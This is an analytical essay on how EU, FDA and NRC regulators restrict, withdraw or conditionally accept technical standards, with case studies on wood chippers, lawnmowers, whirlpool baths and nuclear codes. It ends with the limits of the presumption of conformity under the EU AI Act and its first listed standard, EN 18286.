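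The limits for the product itself have to come from elsewhere, ideally from standards for particular kinds of device. In an undated presentation from July 2024 or later, the European Commission counted only 26 listed standards under the Medical Device Regulation, 9% of those it had requested. Some of the 26, including ISO 14971, are general. Many manufacturers therefore have a listed standard for managing risk but none that sets safety limits for their device, so they and their notified bodies have to work out those limits case by case.

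## Withdrawing a standard and acting against products that comply with it

Restrictions and annexes leave a faulty standard on the list. The Commission can also remove the standard, which ends the presumption of conformity for every clause, including the sound ones.

Most standards leave the list because a newer edition has replaced them. The Commission lists the new edition and sets a date on which the old one loses its presumption of conformity. Until then, manufacturers can use either. When the Commission withdraws a standard because it is unsafe, there may be no new edition, and manufacturers must then make their own case on every hazard, as excavator makers did for visibility.

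### The wood chippers

The clearest machinery case is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision 2014/934/EU* (2014), which withdrew EN 13525, the standard for wood chippers. A worker feeds branches by hand into a horizontal chute, and rollers pull the branches towards the blades. The French Ministry of Agriculture's *Directive on the safety of in-service wood chippers* (2016) describes how people were killed or injured. Some had climbed into the chute to clear it, some had a glove or sleeve snag on a branch, and some were attached to a rope that the machine dragged in. The victims could not reach the stopping devices, or the devices did not work.

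France objected to the standard for chippers in July 2012. In December 2014, 29 months later, the European Commission concluded that chippers designed to the standard presented major risks and that fatal accidents had already occurred.

France had named only two clauses, one on stopping the feed and one on the feeding and chipping parts, so the Commission could easily have written a restriction. It did not explain why it withdrew the whole standard instead. It probably did so because the main danger of a chipper is being dragged into the blades, and a presumption that leaves out that danger is of little use.

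There was no transition period. The decision took effect by its own terms on 8 January 2015, twenty days after publication, but the French ministry dated the withdrawal from 13 March, when the next full list of standards came out. A company that sold a chipper in February could not be sure whether the machine still had a presumption of conformity.

Similar cases for toys and medical devices are hard to find. The European Commission's page of objections includes three notices about medical standards, two on condoms and one on biological testing, but does not show how the objections were resolved. In the best documented toy case, the Commission restricted the standard, EN 71-1. Restriction is usually the sensible choice when only a few clauses are at fault, because the rest of the standard keeps its legal effect. Governments may also find a narrow measure easier to accept.

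### Transition periods when the reason is a hazard

The overlap between editions gives manufacturers time to prepare, and its length varies widely. In the European Commission's May 2024 summary of machinery standards, a standard for pressure-sensitive safety mats lost its presumption of conformity on the day of the notice, while one on preventing explosions kept it for another 32 months. The overlap is 18 months for several more recent entries, including the old standard on minimum gaps to avoid crushing, which kept its presumption from March 2021 to September 2022.

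A long transition does little harm if the new edition mostly tidies up the text, but it is harder to defend if the old edition lets people get hurt. Companies need time to redesign and retool, and they relied on a document that the Commission had endorsed. But a machine sold on the last day of the transition may stay in use for ten years or more, so 18 months of extra sales can expose people to the hazard for many more years.

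Whirlpool baths are the worst example, although they fall under the law on electrical equipment, not the laws on machinery, toys or medical devices. The Netherlands objected to their standard, EN 60335-2-60, in December 2014. It argued that the standard took too little account of the rules for electrical installations, and that a first defect could cause a fatal electric shock. CEN and CENELEC agreed a new draft with the Netherlands in 2021 but had still not offered it to the Commission four years later.

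In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1457*, the European Commission accepted that the standard did not meet the law's safety objectives. It postponed the withdrawal to 18 January 2027, just over twelve years after the objection, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

The same decision restricted EN 60335-1, the main standard for household appliances, because Germany had shown that one of its tests was faulty. The test checks whether a person can touch moving parts, but its probe did not realistically represent a human hand. The European Commission added an entry with the restriction immediately but left the old, unrestricted entry in place until January 2027. For those 18 months, a manufacturer could cite either entry for the same text, making the restriction close to useless.

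| Standard | Hazard | Notice of the change | End of the old presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 13525, wood chippers | Being dragged into the blades | 19 December 2014 | 8 January or 13 March 2015 |
| EN 71-1, wave rollers | Crushed or severed fingers | 10 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| EN 60335-2-60, whirlpool baths | Fatal electric shock | 18 July 2025 | 18 January 2027 |
| EN 60335-2-77:2006, electric lawnmowers | Cuts from the blade | 8 April 2011 | 1 September 2013 |

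The length of the transition does not follow the severity of the injury. Makers of wave rollers got no time at all, while makers of whirlpool baths got a year and a half despite a risk of death. One difference is that people had already been hurt by the chippers and a wave roller, whereas the Commission cited no accident with a whirlpool bath. Manufacturers' convenience seems to weigh more when the victims are still hypothetical. (Some long transitions are simply corrections of mistakes, like the one for the republished 2018 edition of EN 474-1.)

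### Acting against a product that meets the standard

A government can act against a product before the list changes. Under the safeguard procedure in Article 11 of the 2006 Machinery Directive, a state that finds a CE-marked machine liable to endanger people must take action against it, such as stopping its sale, banning new supplies or restricting its movement.

The state must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states what it has done and why. It must specify whether the machine breaches the essential requirements, the manufacturer misapplied a standard, or the standard itself is at fault. The Commission consults the parties and decides whether the measure was justified. If the state blames the standard and stands by its view, the case moves to a formal objection, so one dangerous machine can lead to a change in the presumption for all machines of that type.

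If the Commission finds a state's ban justified, the other states must also act. If it does not, the state can no longer defend the ban. The most instructive case concerns a lawnmower.

### The lawnmower with the 87 mm gap

Global Garden Products Italy made the Stiga Collector 35 EL, an electric lawnmower. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had examined it against the 2006 edition of the lawnmower standard, which set no precise minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 edition required at least 120 mm.

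In April 2013 the Latvian consumer authority took samples from a distributor as part of a joint European check on lawnmowers. A Slovenian laboratory tested one against the 2010 edition and measured a gap of 87 mm. The authority asked the distributor to stop selling the mower, and in June 2015 the Commission found Latvia's measure justified.

The company went to court, arguing that it had been entitled to rely on the 2006 edition for its mower. The Commission replied that the 2006 edition had been listed under an older machinery directive and had lost its effect when that directive was repealed in December 2009. On this view, mower makers had no listed standard for about 15 months, until the 2010 edition appeared on the list in April 2011.

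In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected this and annulled the Commission's decision. It reasoned that the 2006 directive gives a presumption to listed standards whether or not they were listed under it, so an old listing continues until the Commission expressly ends it. The only published guidance was a footnote, under which the presumption generally ends on the withdrawal date set by the standards body. CENELEC had set 1 September 2013, so the mower had its presumption through 31 August 2013.

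The court relied on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to foresee how the law applies to them. It also considered the practical effect of the Commission's reading, which it estimated would have left manufacturers with about 200 fewer usable standards at the end of 2009.

The General Court said that Latvia and the Commission could still have used the safeguard procedure against a mower that met the 2006 edition, but they would have had to prove a breach of the essential requirements. They had shown only that the mower failed a different edition, and the court did not hold that the mower was safe.

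Latvia treated a stricter new text as proof that the old one was inadequate, which is much the same mistake Germany made in one of its arguments about wave rollers. The directive requires guards to be "at an adequate distance from the danger zone", so to win, Latvia would probably have needed evidence that a hand or foot could reach the blade across 87 mm in ordinary use. The new limit of 120 mm could have supported that evidence but could not replace it.

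After the judgment, Latvia confirmed that it had assessed the mower only against the 2010 edition. The European Commission therefore found the ban unjustified in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018). This was five years after Latvia first acted, and nobody had settled whether an 87 mm gap was dangerous.

The judgment is fair to the manufacturer, which had followed the published rules, but it also shows how much harder a transition period can make enforcement. The Commission allowed the two editions to overlap for almost 29 months without marking the older one as unsafe. During that time, a state that wanted to enforce the better rule had to prove the danger from scratch. The court said that if the Commission considered the old edition inadequate, it should have published an earlier end date or otherwise said so in the Official Journal.

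The Commission's later reasoning about blenders resembles the argument it lost. Germany objected in December 2014 to the standard for kitchen machines because the probe used to check whether someone could touch a running blade was not based on human measurements. In July 2016 the Commission left the standard out of its first list under a new electrical directive. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1464* (2025), that omission ended the presumption, and the Commission formally refused to list the standard only in July 2025. The electrical directive is worded differently, so the lawnmower judgment may not apply to it. But the Commission warned manufacturers of the blade hazard poorly by dropping the standard silently and giving its reasons nine years later.

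### Products already sold

Withdrawing a standard does not make existing products illegal. A product's legality depends on the law that applied when it was first placed on the market, and the lawnmower kept its presumption for that purpose even though the 2006 edition later expired. But the presumption can be rebutted at any time, so an authority with evidence of danger can still stop further sales or order a recall.

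In 2013, Sweden's work environment authority decided that Brunswick, a manufacturer of machines that reset bowling pins, had to correct the machines it had already sold, replace them, or take them back and pay compensation. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Brunswick Bowling Products v Commission* (2023), the faults included a poor view of the danger zone and walkways only 190 mm wide. But even this strict authority did not require Brunswick to widen the walkways on existing machines, so it required less of them than of new ones.

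The Brunswick case was easier for Sweden than a case against a fully compliant machine would have been, because Sweden also accused the company of applying some standards incorrectly. The process was still slow, as the Commission ordered a study from independent experts and did not endorse the Swedish measures until December 2018. The other member states then had to act too, but they did not have to require identical technical changes.

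France relied mainly on employers to deal with the wood chippers already in use, which the ministry estimated at several thousand. The ministry stressed that the withdrawal did not make them all non-compliant and told employers to examine each one. Those with a direct risk of dragging someone in had to be made safe within 12 months, and the others within 18. Until then, employers had to take precautions or stop using the machine. The deadlines ran from the directive of August 2016, so a dangerous chipper could legally go without a permanent repair until more than two and a half years after the Commission's decision.

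### What James Elliott decided

The lawnmower judgment built on *James Elliott Construction*, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had decided three months earlier. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock to go under the floors of a new building. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder sued the supplier. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard.

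The Court of Justice held that it could. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and lists the result, and the Court held that this was enough to make the standard part of EU law. The General Court further concluded that a decision to list a standard is a legal act that someone can ask the court to annul.

In practice, challenging a listing decision in court is probably not a useful remedy for a person injured because of a gap. Cuccuru, in *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards*, considers five groups of possible applicants and concludes that such challenges are unlikely to succeed. He also questions whether the court is suited to such technical issues. The formal objection is slow, but it remains the realistic route.

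The second result of the Irish case matters more to manufacturers. The supplier could not use the standard's presumption to settle whether the rock was of good enough quality under ordinary Irish sales law. The presumption helps a product enter the market but does not decide every later dispute between private parties.

### Does following the standard protect a firm from liability?

The main EU law on compensation claims is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under its 1985 predecessor. Under both, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

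A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take safety requirements into account, so compliance with a good standard is helpful but not conclusive evidence for the manufacturer.

The directive provides a defence for defects that are due to compliance with legal requirements, but it applies only if the law caused the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the chipper standard did not prevent manufacturers from exceeding its minimum protection. A company that could have fitted a better stop bar will therefore struggle to rely on this defence.

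Another defence is available if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Some countries may exclude this defence. Elsewhere, it could help with an unknown gap, but hardly with one the Commission has described in the Official Journal. A published objection or a series of similar accidents would also make it hard to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

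Until the Commission acts on a known gap, an authority must therefore presume that a compliant product meets the requirement, but an injured customer may still win compensation for the hazard the standard missed. Courts could disagree about how much weight to give the presumption in such a claim, because *James Elliott* concerned a contract, not an injury. The safest course for a manufacturer is to fix the hazard as soon as it learns of it, whether or not the standard is still listed.

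### Should the Commission withdraw standards more often?

The argument for withdrawal is that a flawed standard on the list gives buyers and manufacturers false assurance, and Latvia's failure shows how hard the burden of proof can be for an authority that disagrees to meet. Leaving the full presumption in place also gives the standards bodies little reason to hurry. In the whirlpool case, an agreed draft went unused for years while the old text kept all its legal force.

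The argument against withdrawing a standard is that it leaves companies and inspectors with no common yardstick. After excavators lost their presumption of conformity on visibility, official bodies recommended test objects of different heights. Withdrawal also did not lead to a quick revision of the chipper standard. The replacement, CEN's *Forestry machinery* (2020), appeared in April 2020, more than five years after the withdrawal, although the French ministry had hoped for one within about two years.

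But the French experience also weakens the reply. The French Ministry of Agriculture said the standard still existed and "only its legal significance has changed". The ministry kept using the standard's limits on the force a worker needs to apply to the safety bar to stop the rollers, which were 150 newtons on the horizontal part and 200 on the vertical parts. It also added its own list of common faults and remedies. Inspectors could still use the limits without having to presume that a machine built to them was safe.

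Losing a benchmark for judging products is a reason to publish interim criteria on the day of withdrawal, not to keep an unsafe standard on the list. Restricting a standard is still better than withdrawing it when the fault is easy to isolate, as it was with the wave roller, but withdrawal is better when the standard fails to protect against the product's main danger or when nobody can tell which of its results to trust.

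## Accepting a standard with conditions: US medical devices and nuclear plants

A regulator that knows what a standard lacks can keep the standard and add the missing part itself, as two American regulators do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can accept a standard without its weak clauses and refer manufacturers to other documents instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and writes the missing requirement into law.

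A European restriction leaves the manufacturer to make its own case. A condition lets the company keep using the standard if it also does what the regulator has added. The NRC's conditions fully fit this description, while the FDA's method falls somewhere between a restriction and a condition.

### How the FDA recognises part of a standard

Since 1997 American law has required the FDA to recognise suitable standards, in whole or in part. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can then submit a declaration of conformity, which states that the device meets the standard. According to *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*, the FDA's page on the system, this may reduce the test documentation the manufacturer must supply. The benefit resembles the European presumption, but FDA staff read the application before the device goes on sale.

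Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the law gives the agency 60 calendar days to decide. FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) lists three possible decisions: complete recognition, partial recognition or refusal. For a partial recognition, the agency lists the excluded clauses by number and title and gives its reasons for what it accepted and what it excluded. It publishes refusals and the reasons for them in a separate database. A manufacturer can still use a rejected standard as ordinary evidence, but can't submit a declaration of conformity to it.

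Each recognised standard has a public information sheet, which typically gives the extent of recognition, the reasons, the relevant dates and any transition period. For standards on particular products, the sheet also lists examples of the devices concerned.

### Three words and one clause

ISO 10993-1 is the general standard for checking whether the materials in a medical device could harm the body. ISO published a new edition in November 2025, and the FDA recognised part of it on 25 May 2026. NAMSA's *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* (2026) and Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard* (2026) report the following main points of the FDA's recognition entry.

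| Field | Entry for ISO 10993-1:2025 |
|---|---|
| Extent of recognition | Partial |
| First exclusion | The phrase "consumer products or" in clause 6.5.11.3 |
| Reason | Conflict with Attachment G of the FDA's 2023 guidance on biocompatibility |
| Second exclusion | Clause 6.9, on estimating biological risk |
| Reason | Conflict with ISO 14971:2019 |
| Transition | Declarations to the 2018 edition accepted until 1 July 2029 |

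For devices that touch only intact skin, Clause 6.5.11.3 lets a manufacturer treat the biological risk as low if the materials have a history of safe use, with similar contact, in consumer products or medical devices. The FDA's own list of skin-contact materials, in Attachment G, does not include some materials used in consumer products.

Suppose a company makes a heart-monitor patch from a plastic that is common in watch straps. Under the full clause, it could cite the straps as a reason not to test the patch. The FDA also requires the company to check Attachment G, including the criteria that rule materials out. The exclusion is narrow because the company can still cite earlier medical devices made from the same plastic.

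The second exclusion is broader. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes biological risk estimation as working out how probable and how severe a biological harm is. The FDA considers that clause 6.9 conflicts with the parts of ISO 14971 on estimating, evaluating and controlling risk, so manufacturers have to follow ISO 14971 instead. (This is the standard whose European edition once carried seven declared deviations.)

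The FDA did not explain what the conflict is. Ozturk, in *ISO 10993-1:2025*, plausibly attributes it to a method of scoring risks in clause 6.9, but manufacturers would be better off hearing this from the agency. The FDA did tell manufacturers what to use instead, which the European Commission did not do when it restricted the visibility clause for excavators.

Neither exclusion followed an accident. The FDA compared the new text with its own guidance and with another standard it had recognised. Comparing texts is a good way to find contradictions, but it can reveal only hazards that the guidance or the other standard already covers.

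The entry also leaves some questions open. The new edition requires manufacturers to consider damage to genes for every category of device with prolonged contact, while the FDA's guidance asks for this only in some categories. The FDA mentions the mismatch in a note but excludes nothing. The standard is more lenient on fever-causing substances from a device's materials, which its tables omit and the FDA's table includes. NAMSA finds no detailed answer to this in the entry. It cautiously advises evaluating everything in either set of tables, or asking the FDA at a meeting before applying.

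### How many entries are partial

Nobody appears to have published the share of standards in the FDA's database that the agency recognizes only in part. The closest analysis is *Unpacking Averages CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software* (2024), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The firm downloaded the database twice and found 1,671 standards on 20 September 2024 and 1,552 on 10 October, but it sorted them by subject and year, not by extent of recognition.

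The FDA's official notices don't always show that a recognition is partial. In the notice scheduled for 24 August, FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), three of the 32 changes to existing entries carry the label "Extent of recognition". The row for ISO 10993-1 lacks that label and records only that a newer version has replaced the old one, so a reader has to open the information sheet to learn that the FDA recognizes only part of the standard.

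The FDA checks standards against its own detailed guidance, so it will find mismatches that the European Commission would have no reason to look for. A high share of standards with restrictions would therefore not necessarily mean that American standards are worse than the European machinery standards, of which only 0.6% had a restriction.

### The nuclear code and its numbered conditions

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes codes for building, inspecting and operating the pressure-bearing parts of nuclear plants. The codes are voluntary until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopts them in section 50.55a of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.55a). That section makes them compulsory for boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors.

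The current text, in eCFR's *Codes and standards*, first lists the editions that the NRC has adopted, some from the 1960s. It then sets numbered conditions on their use. Some conditions ban a clause. Others change a number, such as requiring certain inspectors to renew their certification every three years instead of every five. For ultrasonic inspectors, the NRC requires the 2010 edition's training prerequisites instead of those in newer editions. A few conditions relax the code, including one that lets operators carry out remote visual checks from further away, or in dimmer light, if the inspector can still detect the relevant defects.

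Another condition, which applies to several editions, covers parts of a metal containment that inspectors cannot reach. If the accessible parts show signs that the hidden parts may have deteriorated, the operator must evaluate the hidden parts and report the type and likely extent of the damage and the repairs needed. This stops an operator from treating a clean inspection of one area as proof that another is sound.

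### Testing a containment after cutting into it

The containment is the structure around a reactor that is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Operators sometimes cut a large opening in it to replace a steam generator or other heavy equipment, then close the opening.

For metal containments, condition (b)(2)(ix)(J) requires a Type A test after any such major modification, before the plant returns to service. In this test, the operator pressurises the whole containment and measures the leakage. The NRC says in the condition that the test is "to provide assurance of both containment structural integrity and leak-tight integrity". Checking only the new weld could show that the weld was sound, but not that the whole structure still held pressure.

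The condition gives examples of a major modification and refers the operator to another part of the regulations for the test pressure and the acceptable result. The operator therefore knows when to test, how to test and what counts as a pass, whereas excavator makers in 2015 had no such information.

The condition also applies to every edition from 2007 to the latest one adopted, so the NRC does not have to rewrite it each time. In 2021 the European Commission made a mistake when it rewrote its notice on EN 474-1 for a new edition. Wording like the NRC's would have made that mistake less likely.

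Other conditions on metal containments have been dropped for newer editions of the code. Seven provisions apply to operators using the 2001 edition, but only two, the Type A test and the relaxed rule on remote viewing, apply to those using the 2021 edition. The most likely explanation is that ASME has incorporated some of the NRC's additions into the code. One condition, on the seals that keep water away from hidden metal, takes its inspection schedule from the 2017 edition and applies only to earlier editions, so the NRC seems to have extended a newer rule to plants still using the older text.

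Long lists of conditions are also hard to maintain. In the July 2026 version, a condition on inspecting welds from one side refers to several provisions in paragraph (b)(2)(xv), which is now empty and marked "Reserved". The condition concerns only editions from before 2007, so the error probably does little harm, but the Commission made the same sort of clerical error with excavators.

### Sorting the optional alternatives

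ASME also publishes code cases, which are optional alternatives to rules in the code. A plant might use one to inspect a pipe differently. The NRC reviews code cases separately and publishes the results in regulatory guides.

| Guide | What it lists |
|---|---|
| 1.84 | Acceptable code cases on design, fabrication and materials, with any conditions |
| 1.147 | Acceptable code cases on inspecting plants in service, with any conditions |
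| 1.192 | Acceptable code cases on operation and maintenance, with any conditions |
| 1.262 | Code cases approved without conditions, from July 2025 |
| 1.193 | Code cases not approved for generic use |

The first four guides are part of the regulation. NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Code Cases* (2014) explains that Guide 1.193 is not. The guide is still useful because it records refusals, so an operator can see that the NRC has looked at a code case and not approved it for general use. By contrast, when a standard is missing from the EU list of harmonised standards, the Commission may have refused it, not yet assessed it, or dropped it without comment, as it did with the standard for blenders.

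In the same 2014 rule, the NRC amended its regulations in response to a petition from Raymond West, who wanted it to consider alternatives to the code cases it had approved. When a standard is compulsory, operators need some way to have alternatives considered, because otherwise an operator with a better method would have to wait for ASME and the NRC to adopt it.

### Conditions compared with European restrictions

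| | EU restriction | FDA partial recognition | NRC condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the gap | Usually a member state or the Commission, often after an accident | FDA staff, when they review a standard | The NRC, when it reviews an edition or code case |
| Substitute requirement | Usually none | Sometimes a reference to guidance or another standard | Often a binding requirement |
| Published reasons | In the recitals of the decision | On the information sheet, sometimes very briefly | In the documents for the rule, and occasionally in the condition |
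| Speed of change | 10 months for excavators, 20 for wave rollers | 60 days to answer a request; usable once in the database | A formal rule, often years after the new edition |

The most important difference between the European and American systems is when the check takes place. The best-known European restrictions came after the Commission's first check had missed something. American regulators have a stronger reason to read a standard closely, because their own staff will use it to judge applications or inspect plants. This does not prove that they miss less, since nobody has compared injuries from the gaps each system failed to find.

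The US and Europe differ only partly in whether they supply substitutes for the inadequate parts of a standard. The European Commission's note on finger paints set a stricter limit than the standard did, and that limit worked much like a condition. The FDA's substitutes are also weaker than they appear, because its guidance documents are not binding and a manufacturer may propose another approach.

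The Commission explains its reasons more fully than the FDA does. Its wave-roller decision sets out Germany's argument, the committee's reply and its own conclusion, whereas the FDA explained its decision on clause 6.9 only by naming a conflict.

The FDA is by far the fastest of the three. It recognised the new ISO 10993-1 about six months after publication, and manufacturers could use the database entry three months before the official notice was due. The FDA can also change an entry without a new edition of the standard, as it did in February 2026 when it issued a notice altering the extent of recognition for ISO 7886-2, on syringes for power-driven pumps.

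The FDA can act this quickly partly because it doesn't consult first. Its notices take effect immediately, with no prior comment period, according to FDA slides on the system. Manufacturers can comment at any time. The Commission, by contrast, has to hear interested parties and a committee of governments before it restricts a listed standard. The FDA's approach is easier to defend when a change protects patients than when it only adds paperwork.

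The FDA's policy on transition periods is also clearer than the Commission's practice. The FDA weighs how delay would affect public health against how hard the change would be for manufacturers, and it may allow a short transition or none when a public health problem is emerging. The three-year transition for ISO 10993-1 is long, but the FDA has not declared the older edition unsafe. Giving whirlpool baths that could electrocute someone 18 more months would have been hard to justify under the same policy.

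The NRC is slow to accept new editions because each condition is law. In July 2026 the newest edition of ASME's main code on the list was from 2021, even though the list's 2017, 2019 and 2021 editions came out two years apart. In *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases*, the NRC approved code cases that needed no conditions through a direct final rule, a quicker procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose.

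### What conditions cost

A regulator can add a good requirement only if it employs people who understand the engineering. Technical and clinical staff throughout the FDA's device centre help develop standards and decide which ones to recognise. They therefore know the standards well, but the agency may be judging a standard that its own experts helped write.

In its 2015 proposal, *Incorporation by Reference of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Codes and Code Cases*, the NRC conceded that quantified costs and benefits alone did not justify the rule. It found the rule worthwhile only when it also counted benefits it could not quantify, including safety. This is a reasonable way to treat rare accidents, but it makes the case for the conditions depend on judgement. The NRC reasoned similarly when it later adopted the 2021 edition, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021-2022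 Code Editions*, and added that its practice of adopting parts of the codes was decades old and gave the industry stability.

Conditions can also turn a voluntary standard into very detailed regulation. Section 50.55a is now about 143,000 characters long. Under one condition, a trainee ultrasonic inspector can qualify for the first level with 175 hours of experience instead of 250, if at least 125 were in the field and 50 were extra laboratory practice. The New Approach of 1985 was meant to keep this kind of detail out of European law.

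The FDA has mostly avoided this because the standards it recognizes remain voluntary, so manufacturers can satisfy the agency in other ways. It can be this flexible because it reviews applications before sale. Most European excavators and toys reach the market without that review, so a vague substitute would give their makers more freedom to choose the easiest interpretation.

The Commission could have attached a condition to EN 474-1 in 2015, keeping the presumption of conformity on visibility only for machines that passed a test with an object 1.0 m high. Manufacturers and inspectors would then have had a single figure to use. But CECE maintained that some machines could not meet it, and the Commission would have had to resolve that dispute first. The restriction it chose instead required only a finding that the existing clause was too weak, so the Commission could publish it within ten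 months and leave the harder engineering question to others.

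## What the EU AI Act lets a standard prove

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes its rules on standards largely from product law, including the presumption of conformity and the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a standard's listing. In some circumstances, the Commission can also write missing technical rules itself, a power closer to the NRC's. The effect of a restriction would depend on what the AI is for, since many uses need no outside check before sale anyway.

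### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which it sorts by risk, and for general-purpose AI models, which it sorts by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

An AI system can be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, or justice and elections. A program that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check under EU law, such as a lift, or because it is itself such a product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

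The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, may conclude that its system has a use listed in Annex III but poses no significant risk. The system is then exempt from the requirements, although the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Whether any standard matters can therefore depend on the provider's own judgement.

High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Section 3 adds duties for the provider as a company, including a quality management system under Article 17. The division between the two sections determines how much the first listed AI standard can prove.

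General-purpose AI models, including large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into products. Their providers have obligations under a different chapter, Chapter V. If a company builds its hiring program on such a model, the program and the model are subject to different rules.

### How far the presumption reaches

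Under *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a system or model that follows a listed standard meets the Section 2 requirements or the Chapter V obligations, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The quotation is from artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the amended text.

Every presumption under the Act is therefore partial unless the listed standards together cover all of its requirements. If the hiring program's provider follows a listed standard on data, the authorities must presume that its data meet the Act's requirements, but they need not presume anything about human oversight.

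The European Commission put this less carefully in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, writing that manufacturers who rely on listed standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. That leaves out both limits on the presumption, which evidence can rebut and which covers only what the standard covers. A hiring company that took the Commission's sentence literally might stop checking too soon.

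A formal objection to an AI standard follows the general procedure in the 2012 regulation. A national authority can also act against a particular AI system and attribute the problem to the standard. If the Commission finds the authority's action justified and agrees that the standard caused the problem, it must start the objection procedure itself.

### EN 18286, the first listed standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. The Commission listed it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures. That was about three months after adoption, which is fast compared with the roughly 19 months some toy standards waited. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*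 (2026).

EN 18286 describes how organisations in any sector should set up, run and maintain a quality management system for AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything", but also describes it as one of the first building blocks of a larger set.

The standard's Annex ZA, its version of Annex Z, reportedly links it to only two passages of the Act. Article 17(1) requires a documented quality management system, including procedures for testing an AI system before, during and after development. The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.

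Accounts of the listing do not mention a restriction, but only the annex to the decision can confirm whether there is one. The mapping is so narrow that a restriction would have little to remove.

### Does the presumption cover quality management at all?

Read literally, the AI Act gives no presumption of conformity for Article 17, the article that EN 18286 is mainly about. Article 17 is in Section 3, and the sentence in Article 40 that grants the presumption mentions only Section 2 and the obligations on general-purpose models. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

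In July 2026, legislators passed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, without changing the sentence to fix this. They added a paragraph telling the Commission to request documents, including standards where appropriate, that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. That paragraph refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3, as though one already existed for both.

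The new paragraph is the best argument for a wider presumption. It also seems odd for the Commission to request and list a standard on Article 17 if the listing has almost no legal effect. A provider that relied on the listing could invoke legal certainty, the principle that decided the lawnmower case.

The literal reading still fits the text better. The new paragraph sets out what the Commission is to request, and a request for future documents is a weak basis for a presumption that the main rule does not grant. Legislators have also written a wider rule elsewhere, in the Medical Device Regulation, which expressly extends its presumption to process requirements. They should amend Article 40 to do the same, or state that EN 18286 is only evidence of good practice.

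On the literal reading, EN 18286, the first AI standard, gives a presumption only that the provider drew up its technical documentation on time and keeps it current. The standard reportedly does not cover the next part of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance with the requirements.

Even on the generous reading, EN 18286 is a process standard with the same limit as ISO 14971. An auditor could confirm that the hiring company has a testing procedure, but not that the program treats applicants fairly.

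The amendment may give EN 18286 a firmer legal effect for machinery. Legislators moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies in full and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including those of Article 17. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards to claim the presumption of conformity under machinery law. A robot maker could therefore have a clearer presumption on quality management than the provider of a hiring program.

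### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a listed standard. It can do so when the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, don't follow the terms of the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights.

The Commission may also adopt common specifications only if no listed standard covers the requirement and it expects to list none within a reasonable period. If a listed standard on robustness turned out to have a gap, the Commission could not simply publish a better rule beside it, the way the NRC does with the ASME code.

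It could probably do so in two steps. A restriction would remove the standard's coverage of the faulty part, and the Commission could then argue that no listed standard covers that part. Success would depend on how the courts read "covers", and nobody appears to have tried it. The Commission would also have to show that one of the first conditions applied, for example that the standard did not meet the request.

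Common specifications can have gaps too. A member state that finds one must explain it to the Commission, which assesses the complaint and may amend the text. This could be faster than correcting a standard, because the Commission would not have to wait for CEN and CENELEC, but the Commission would be judging its own work.

A provider that doesn't follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This is stricter than the rule for standards, which a provider can ignore as long as it meets the law's requirements in some other way. When the Commission lists a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the specification or the overlapping part.

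### What a restriction does for biometric systems

The Act has one explicit rule on restricted standards, and it applies only to the biometric systems in the first point of Annex III, such as programs that identify people from their faces. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, a provider that has applied the listed standards or common specifications may assess such a system itself. Otherwise, the provider must involve a notified body in the assessment.

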